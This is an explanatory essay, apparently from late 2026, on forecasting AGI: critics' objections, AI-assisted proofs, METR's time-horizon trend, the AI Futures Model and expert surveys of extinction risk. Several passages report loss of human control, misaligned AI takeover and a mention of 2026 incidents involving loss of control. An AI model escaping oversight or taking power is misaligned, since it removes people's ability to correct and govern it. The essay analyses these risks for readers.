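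The second kind of scepticism has many more supporters among AI researchers. The *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, included a survey in which 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey is a useful record of opinion at the time but a weaker guide to late 2026, partly because "current approaches" have changed. Developers have since put far more effort into training models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and into running them as teams of agents. Someone who voted with the majority could regard these changes as more scaling or as the new idea that was needed.

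Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton, François Chollet and Gary Marcus have each named something specific that language models lack, but none of them thinks AGI is impossible.

LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks the missing part is a world model, which lets an agent predict the results of its actions. *Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) quotes his description of common sense as a collection of models that an agent can use to judge "what is likely, what is plausible, and what is impossible". For example, a child who has never seen a particular jug knows roughly what will happen if it is tipped over. LeCun thinks a system trained mainly to predict text will not acquire enough of this knowledge. He thinks it should instead learn from video and other sensory data to predict the features of a scene that matter, ignoring details such as the movement of every leaf. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to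 found a company that builds such systems.

Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on learning by trial and error, thinks language models learn from the wrong source. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that they learn what a person would say, whereas an animal learns what happens when it acts. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes agents that learn continuously over long periods from the effects of their own actions. Current training covers part of this, since a model can try a million programming problems and learn which solutions work, but the learning mostly stops when the company releases the model. Minai also lists continuous, lifelong learning as a requirement for general intelligence.

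Chollet's objection follows from his definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill alone is a poor sign of intelligence, because a developer can give a system almost any level of skill with enough training data. He designed puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 76% on the first version of this test in December 2024. Chollet did not accept that as AGI, and his group has since made harder versions, including one made up of small games without instructions.

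Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has made the same complaint since *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). In his view, neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training examples but do not reliably learn abstract rules. In one of his examples, a network learns to copy binary numbers but is trained only on even ones, which all end in 0. Given an odd number, it still puts a 0 at the end, whereas a person would see that the rule is to copy the number. Marcus wants developers to combine neural networks with systems that manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. He made a related point in his 2026 reply, with Quattrociocchi and Capraro, to the claim that AGI is already here.

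LeCun's objection implies that models should do worst in unfamiliar physical situations, while Marcus's implies that they should break down in long chains of exact reasoning. Marcus's prediction was the first to be severely tested.

### The mathematics of 2026

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow and is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize. About 10,000 AI agents working together found a proof that a fluid pushed by a smooth outside force can "blow up", reaching infinite speed. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that this can happen without an outside force, as Terence Tao (2026) described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*.

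In the same month, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another of the Clay problems. The hypothesis concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Then on 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI, one after the other, released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson (2026) recounted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. This algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs concern the permanent of a square grid of numbers, which has the same formula as the determinant but without the minus signs. Determinants are easy to compute, but the proofs show that no method using only addition and multiplication can compute the permanent in a number of steps that stays manageable as the grid grows.

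Some predicted limits have turned out to be wrong. LeCun argued in 2023 that errors build up in systems that write one word at a time. If each word has a probability *e* of going wrong, an answer of *n* words is entirely right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At an error rate of one in a thousand, a 10,000-word answer would have about one chance in 22,000 of being entirely right. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that a system never notices and corrects its mistakes. The systems of 2026 evidently correct theirs, or have other programs that do so, since a single bad step can ruin a proof and computers have checked the Navier–Stokes and VP ≠ VNP proofs step by step.

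Landgrebe and Smith, in *Intelligence. And what computers still can't do*, described language models as merely computing the most likely sequence of symbols, given the texts they learned from. No text contained a proof of VP ≠ VNP, so if the description is right, it doesn't limit the models as much as it seems to. Van Rooij and colleagues predicted that rigorous tests would expose every impressive system as a decoy, but that prediction has also done badly, because few tests are more rigorous than a proof checker. They could reply that the systems still don't think like people. That would preserve their point about psychology, but they would be conceding that machines don't need to think like people to do this kind of work.

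Marcus's better reply is that a neural network that proposes steps and a symbolic program that checks them form the kind of hybrid he has long recommended. If the systems relied on checkers during their search, the results support his recommendation, even though they count against his doubts about how far companies could get with their current approach.

The machines' originality is harder to judge. Klainerman notes that Buckmaster credits the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa with the ideas behind his and Alpöge's work. According to *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, 2026), Buckmaster also says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about that work, which OpenAI denies. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied an important part of the first Navier–Stokes proof and the agents completed it.

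Klainerman's main objection is that proving theorems is not the creative core of mathematics. He made it in October, before the November proofs. Niels Abel proved in the nineteenth century that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why, by inventing a theory of symmetry that transformed algebra. Klainerman thinks that AI does well when people have already supplied the question and the concepts, and that nothing so far shows it can do what Galois did. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July that within a few years AI would be superhuman at mathematics, including at proposing conjectures and useful definitions. Klainerman calls the prediction irresponsible.

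His distinction is real, and if mathematicians began to build on a concept that a machine had introduced, that would show he was wrong about machines. But his standard is much higher than the one for AGI. Hardly any mathematicians have done what Galois did, and a machine that could only match Abel would still be better than nearly all mathematicians.

### Where the proofs say little

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because, unlike in most skilled work, problems can be stated completely in writing, a computer can check the answers, and failed attempts use only computing time. Thousands of agents can therefore try thousands of ideas and throw nearly all of them away.

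Chollet's objection remains almost as strong as before. Klainerman estimates that the computing for the first Navier–Stokes proof cost many millions of dollars, and a result that took so much searching provides little evidence about how quickly a system can learn something new. This matters less for catastrophic risk than for the theory of intelligence, because anyone who can pay for an expensive ability can still use it.

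The proofs also do not show that a system can learn on the job the way a new employee does, by improving after a colleague points out a mistake. A model can keep notes, but notes may be a poor substitute for skill that grows with practice, and Sutton's objection is strongest here. Long projects are a reasonable test. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people who expect AGI to take a long time should revise their assumptions if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own.

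Physical work resembles these proofs even less. A robot that has to repair a boiler in an unfamiliar cellar can't try 10,000 approaches at once, and it needs the kind of knowledge LeCun says is missing. This difficulty counts against AGI only under definitions that include physical work.

Judgment without quick feedback may be the most important gap, because it affects desk work too. A research director who picks the wrong project may not find out for five years, and may never learn whether the alternative would have gone better. Developers can't easily train a model on such decisions, since they have few examples and no reliable way to score them. The gap offers only limited comfort about misuse, because breaking into a computer, like proving a theorem, usually gives quick feedback. There is also little sign that the gap is permanent. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, reported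 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models are getting better at hard-to-score tasks as well.

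## Projecting measured progress to a date

To estimate when AGI might be built, forecasters usually pick something they can measure, find how fast it is growing, and calculate when it will reach a level that matters. Choosing that level involves the most guesswork, because nobody knows what score on any present measure would amount to AGI.

In an influential early forecast from 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. She used "biological anchors", such as the computation a human brain performs while growing up and the far larger amount it took to evolve the brain. She then projected when a developer could afford that much. Her median date was about 2050, and two years later she moved it to about 2040. The anchors differed by many orders of magnitude, and the method took little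 account of what AI systems could already do, whereas more recent forecasts tend to start from their performance.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of that performance is METR's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because it is hard to tell from an ordinary benchmark score what a model could do in practice.

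As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first estimates how long a human expert takes to do each task. It then runs AI agents on the tasks and fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. The curve falls smoothly from near 1 for very short tasks to near 0 for very long ones, and has the form

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here *P*(*t*) is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the time horizon, or the task length at which that chance is one half, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Success depends on the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two lowers the agent's odds of success by the same factor as going from 10 hours to 20. If β is 1, for example, an agent with a 27-hour horizon has an 80% chance of completing a task of just under seven hours and a 20% chance of completing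 one of 108 hours.

The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them.

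Growth in the time horizon has sped up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The latest figure is about 110 days, or about tenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's January 2026 figures, put growth before 2024 at about threefold a year.

The research group Epoch AI also found that progress had accelerated on three measures of AI ability, but these mostly covered programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Progress in other abilities may not have accelerated as much.

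### From 27 hours to a working month

A person who works 2,000 hours a year works about 167 hours a month. To reach that length, a 27-hour horizon would have to grow by a factor of 6.2, which takes about 2.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take nine to ten months, until around September 2027.

If the trend holds, the best public models will then complete about half of the tasks that resemble METR's and take a skilled person a month, though the models may need only hours. But they couldn't necessarily do an employee's job for a month, because a month's work usually consists of many smaller tasks that depend on colleagues, earlier decisions and changing instructions. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing METR's chart online as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, but that conclusion requires evidence about jobs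 as well as tasks.

An employer might also want a system that succeeds more than half the time. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so it reaches a working month two doublings later, in the spring of 2028. A 50% success rate may be enough for misuse, because an attacker who fails to break into one company can try another.

The starting figure of 27 hours is uncertain because METR has few very long tasks. It expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, but only 31 of those would take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). The newer collection has longer tasks, but most of their human completion times are estimates, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Measuring those times would be expensive because it would mean paying several experts to spend weeks on each task.

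*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) includes a prediction from January 2026 that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and probably between 15 and 40. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for the model released two and a half months earlier. The 95% confidence interval for the Opus 4.6 estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current doubling time, the two ends of that interval are 13 months of progress apart.

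Cotra, who by then worked at METR, decided that her prediction had been much too low and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. That guess concerned tasks like those in METR's older collection, and the newer tasks are harder. So the November figure of 27 hours doesn't show which guess was better, even though it looks closer to her original prediction.

An error in the measured level of the horizon shifts the projected date only a little, because the horizon grows quickly. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in human completion times. A systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, which would move the September 2027 date by about four months. The doubling time changed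 by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, which could distort both the estimated horizon and its doubling time. An error in the doubling time matters more the further ahead the projection goes. If the horizon went back to doubling every seven months, as it did before 2024, it would reach a working month in mid-2028.

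### Whether the tasks resemble real work

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's time horizon is badly misleading because most of METR's tasks have answers that can be checked, while real work often doesn't. He used figures that OpenAI and Google published about how well AI does on work inside the companies to calculate an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The horizons he extrapolated from METR's chart for comparable models were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

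Naam estimated each model's METR horizon from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rather than using METR's measurements directly. Part of the gap between these estimates and the companies' figures could therefore come from the conversion. He also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, which could greatly lower a horizon measured at 80% success. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect system would only just reach 80%, and an excellent one might have a horizon of a few minutes.

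But the gap is probably real, even if it is smaller than Naam thinks. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models do worse on tasks from OpenAI's own employees than on METR's original tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on work from Epoch AI, and none of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's own index, met the standard Epoch would expect from an employee.

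How far this delays the forecasts depends on whether the gap is growing. If the horizon for real work is 33 times shorter than METR's but doubles just as often, it will reach any given length only about 18 months later. Naam's more important claim is that the real-work horizon is also growing much more slowly, in which case no fixed delay would correct the forecasts. His evidence for this covers only June to October 2026 at one company, which is too little to establish a trend.

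METR has begun to test judgment directly. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, according to Faisal, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier it had rated every model "clearly below the bar".

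These results are weak evidence about dates, because METR has only a few such tasks and no scale for measuring how quickly models are improving at them. But they show why a forecast of a month-long horizon on checkable tasks should not count as a forecast of AGI, since a system without this kind of judgment would fail several of the definitions.

### The scale and the shape of the curve

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to measuring how fast AI is improving, arguing that AI ability has no scale on which equal steps mean equal gains. Temperature does have one, since a rise of one degree Celsius is the same increase from any starting point. A model that goes from 80% to 90% on a test may have improved a little or a lot. Measuring ability in hours may not solve this, because nobody knows whether going from one hour to two takes as much new ability as going from 100 to 200.

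Lewis is right that a straight line on METR's chart does not prove that intelligence is growing exponentially, but forecasters don't always need to know that. The horizon can help them predict when models will complete month-long software tasks, even if equal steps on the chart don't represent equal gains in ability. The objection is much stronger when they use the horizon to predict something else, such as AGI, because they then have to guess how task length translates into general ability. The objection also means that they have no reason beyond the past trend to expect the line to stay straight.

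The line could bend upwards. People who can manage a one-year project can usually manage a two-year project, because they know how to plan, keep records and recover from mistakes. An AI system that learned to do the same might suddenly be able to complete tasks of almost any length. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before. The time for *n* doublings is then

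36 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

The horizon would reach a working month after 8.7 months, compared with 9.5 on the ordinary exponential, and a working year of 2,000 hours after 17 months, compared with 22. But because the doubling times can never add up to more than 36 months, the horizon would become infinite within three years, which never happens on the ordinary exponential. It would be hard to tell the two curves apart using data from the next few months, even though they lead to completely different forecasts for 2030.

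The line could also flatten. *METR Time Horizons* argues that growth has been unusually fast because developers have been spending a rising share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Once that share is large, it can't keep rising so quickly, so growth should slow in 2026 or 2027. The doubling time of 3.6 months shows no sign of a slowdown yet, but the predicted period still has a year left.

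### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has built a computer model that tries to address some of these problems. Its best-known members are Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Eli Lifland. The model forecasts when a company will develop an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. An Automated Coder would fall far short of AGI, but the group thinks that automating coding will speed up the rest of AI research.

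The model estimates how much "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) an Automated Coder would require. It originally based this estimate only on METR's time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) listed two large weaknesses of that method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*: it is unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree strongly about how far the curve will bend upwards. In August 2026 they therefore added coding speed-up and revenue as alternative anchors. Each forecaster chooses how to weight the three.

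The revenue anchor uses the annual revenue of the leading AI developer, which has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess how much a company would earn once it had an Automated Coder. Revenue is a useful measure because customers pay for work they find useful, regardless of a model's test scores. But it depends on profit margins and on how much computing power the company reserves for customers.

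Lifland and colleagues give the most weight to the coding speed-up, the factor by which AI help multiplies the output of software engineers. A speed-up of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they track the speed-up minus 1. A simple version of their model assumes that this quantity doubles at regular intervals:

s(t) − 1 = (s₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d).

Here s₀ is the speed-up today, *d* is the doubling time and s(t) is the speed-up after *t* months. In August Kokotajlo estimated that the speed-up was 2, that the speed-up minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The speed-up minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. That gives a date of May 2028.

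Changing one of Kokotajlo's inputs at a time gives these results:

| Changed input | Months from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Speed-up today is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Speed-up today is 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Doubling time is 3.6 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Automated Coder needs a speed-up of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The choice of target makes little difference to the projected date. This is an advantage over the time horizon, for which one forecaster might set a target of a month and another several years. Today's speed-up matters much more, and the evidence about it is poor. An earlier METR study found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought these were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. In an Anthropic survey in April 2026, employees' estimates averaged 4. Kokotajlo chose 2 based on his judgment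 of which evidence to trust.

Surveys may still show how quickly the speed-up is growing. If employees always exaggerate by about the same amount, the trend in their answers could be roughly right even though the level is wrong. Anthropic employees' estimates rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean that the amount above 1 (no speed-up) doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because the latest model was unusually good for its date. Kokotajlo used five months, partly in deference to two colleagues who thought growth was slower.

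Experiments could replace some of this guesswork. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Researchers with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. But everyone had AI help, so the experiment measured the speed-up from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 instead of the total speed-up from AI used in the formula.

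The full model also allows growth to accelerate as AI automates more coding, and it accounts for changes in the supply of computing power and researchers. These additions make the model more realistic, but they add more numbers that somebody has to guess.

### How the forecasts have moved

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes month by month how AI might automate AI research and then surpass people at everything. At the time, they considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later because they thought AGI was more likely to arrive long after 2027 than long before it. Many readers took the title as a firm prediction.

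Their dates have since moved in both directions. When the group published the AI Futures Model around the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved those medians to mid-2028 and mid-2030. New models had done better than the group expected, and both forecasters had shortened their estimates of the horizon's doubling time.

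Kokotajlo had also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, as he assumed, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. A large part of the shift in his forecast therefore came from reinterpreting what the measurements mean.

In August the medians moved slightly earlier. Kokotajlo was struck that the three anchors gave him almost the same date, and took this as a reason for more confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs for all three. The group tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but admitted it might have unconsciously favoured its existing views.

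A larger change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. This is a system that an AI company would rather have than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. It is a harder milestone than an Automated Coder, and in August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

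Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that progress at the company was about twice as fast as before. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to the amount of AI-driven acceleration the group now inferred. Either METR's estimate is too high or the model's range of outcomes was too narrow. The forecast moved by more than a year after one report, so its range should have been wider from the start.

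The methods in the November post also give different dates. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their full model that matched the new acceleration, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Extending employees' estimates of their speed-up gave mid-2028. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that forecasts should move earlier, but puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at a little under 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he warns that a small change in how quickly progress accelerates can shift the date a great deal.

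The group has also graded *AI 2027* against events. In August 2026 it judged that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. It thought the section on early 2026, about the automation of coding, had been very accurate, but the section on mid-2026 had been less accurate. China had apparently not merged its AI projects into a single national effort, and AI had become less prominent in public opinion than predicted. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

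This is a good record for such a specific scenario, and better than most sceptics would have expected. But the events it has predicted correctly so far mostly continued trends that already existed in 2025. Its accuracy about coding is only modest evidence for its most important claims, that automated research will quickly lead to superintelligence and that people may lose control of it, because nobody has yet observed that stage.

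Sarma and colleagues proposed that people who expect AGI to take a long time should reconsider their view once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks. If METR's trend continues, models could complete half of three-week tasks by the summer of 2027. If the horizon is still close to 27 hours by then, people who expect AGI soon should reconsider instead.

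## What surveys of experts show

Forecasters can also ask AI researchers when they expect AGI and how dangerous they think it will be. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey by the research group AI Impacts, which wrote in October 2023 to about 20,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. About 15% of them (2,778 researchers) took part.

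### One survey, several dates

Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 of the researchers about "high-level machine intelligence" rather than AGI. It exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This standard is stricter than most definitions of AGI because it includes physical work. The combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Another 774 researchers forecast when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast did not reach 50% until 2116.

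The 69-year gap is strange. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better could presumably do every job too. Slow adoption shouldn't explain it, because for both questions researchers were told to consider what was feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it, although some may have thought about adoption anyway.

The two questions were also introduced differently. Before estimating when full automation would arrive, researchers estimated when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to go. This may have made them think of obstacles that the question about tasks did not. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but it also exceeded 60 years in their 2016 and 2022 surveys.

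An even smaller change in wording doubled the predicted wait for high-level machine intelligence. Some researchers were asked when the chance that it existed would reach 50%, and their answers put it 17 years away. Others were asked how likely it was to exist after a fixed number of years, and their answers implied a wait of 34 years. A journalist could therefore cite the same survey to report that researchers expect machines to surpass people in 2040, 2047, 2057 or 2116.

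The way of combining answers matters too. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve *F*ᵢ(*t*) to each researcher's answers, showing the probability that the milestone arrives by year *t*. They then averaged the curves of all *N* researchers:

F(t) = (1/N) × [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)].

The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%, so it can be late even when many researchers expect the milestone soon. If 40% of researchers were sure the milestone would arrive by 2035 and the other 60% were sure it would arrive after 2100, the average would stay at 40% from 2035 to 2100, and the headline date would fall after 2100.

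The forecasts also go out of date quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047. Yet the dates for 32 tasks, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average. Grace and colleagues note that the median AGI date on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Their 2047 figure is therefore a poor guide to what the same researchers would say now.

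### The 5% figure

Grace and colleagues asked all respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%. Each researcher also answered one of three questions about the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% for the question with no time limit, 5% for the one about the next 100 years, and 10% for the one limited to disasters that result from people's inability to control AI. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%.

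The 10% figure for loss of control is inconsistent with the 5% figure for all causes, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause a disaster. Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but the groups were random and should have given similar answers. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. This effect could distort comparisons between the odds of loss of control and the odds of misuse, since whichever danger a question describes may seem more likely.

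The 5% also covers outcomes other than extinction. In *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the survey, Grace accepts that many researchers may have been thinking of severe disempowerment or some other terrible outcome, and that literal extinction may account for little of the figure.

Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer, but their average probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. When Grace and colleagues listed eleven scenarios, 73% of researchers thought that dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe from a powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked seventh for extreme concern. A majority considered misaligned goals a very important problem or one of the field's most important, but researchers generally did not think it more valuable to work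 on today than other problems in AI.

### Asking without a prompt

In June and July 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) surveyed researchers who had recently published AI papers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) reports their analysis of 4,260 responses. The survey included the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand, placing each in up to three categories.

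Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk, and 4.0% mentioned alignment and control. Because an answer could belong to both categories, the share that mentioned at least one was between 4.0% and 7.4%. Malicious use was the most common category at 10.6%, followed by incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, calls this a clear corrective to media hype. It does correct the impression that most AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction. But it doesn't refute the 5% figure, because researchers can take the risk of extinction seriously even if it isn't their greatest worry.

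However, someone who firmly believed that AI had a 5% chance of ending human control over the future would probably not name misinformation as their greatest worry. The UCL result therefore suggests that many researchers give a number like 5% when asked, but do not believe it firmly enough for it to guide what they worry about. Another result from the AI Impacts survey by Grace and colleagues supports this interpretation. Of the researchers asked, 55% thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

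Malicious use ranked high, which gives some support to people who consider misuse the main worry. It gives only weak support to fears of catastrophic misuse in particular, because Karanam found that few respondents described a specific use. The category's example answer mentions criminals, armed forces and profit-hungry companies together.

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked whether AGI was inevitable, without defining the term, and 51% of respondents agreed while 24% disagreed. Only 5% of those who agreed named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed.

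### People who already worry about AI

People who work on AI safety give much higher odds. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk polled its attendees, leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. Their median estimate for the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving was 2033. The poll defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, which includes much physical work.

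These respondents know the arguments better than most AI researchers do, but many chose their careers because they already found those arguments convincing, so their concern about AI risk is fairly weak evidence that the risk is real. Their answers about priorities are more surprising. Seventy-three percent wanted the field to put more resources into preventing people from using AI to take power, for example by creating a permanent authoritarian state. On average, they wanted slightly fewer resources to go to preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, although those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more. These answers are about how to change the field's current spending, so they may reflect how neglected each problem is more than how serious it is.

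Selective samples can give even higher estimates. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. They used nearly the same extinction question as AI Impacts, but told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the topic, nine gave a higher answer afterwards and none gave a lower one. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

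Forecasters with a record of accuracy on other subjects ("superforecasters") gave far lower odds in a 2022 tournament that Grace and colleagues describe.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no time limit | 5% |
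| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through inability to control AI | 10% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| Harvard audience before the talk, 2026 | Extinction or severe disempowerment if companies are largely unimpeded | 50% |
| Harvard audience after the talk, 2026 | The same | 70% |

The medians differ by a factor of almost 200, partly because the questions covered different outcomes and dates. Extinction by 2100 is less likely than extinction or disempowerment at any time. But the superforecasters and AI experts answered the same question, and their medians still differed by a factor of eight.

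People outside AI research also report concern. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2026 survey in which most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years. The institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% in the same survey put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above their own limit for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. Respondents were weighing the risk against a goal many of them had worked for, but someone with a low limit could give this answer while thinking catastrophe unlikely. The survey closed before that year's incidents involving loss of control.

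### Odds from individuals

In September 2026 some researchers at leading companies publicly estimated the risk of human extinction from AI. Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Later that month Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said there was at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction, and called this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and took part in the same project as Nanda, told Reuters that the risk was "ramping up pretty fast" and that companies should slow down.

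The two similar figures may mean quite different things, because Nanda's, as reported, has no time limit. Hubinger's is compatible with a 10% risk in every decade, which would add up to more than 50% by 2100, or with a single dangerous period in the next ten years that accounts for nearly all of the risk there will ever be.

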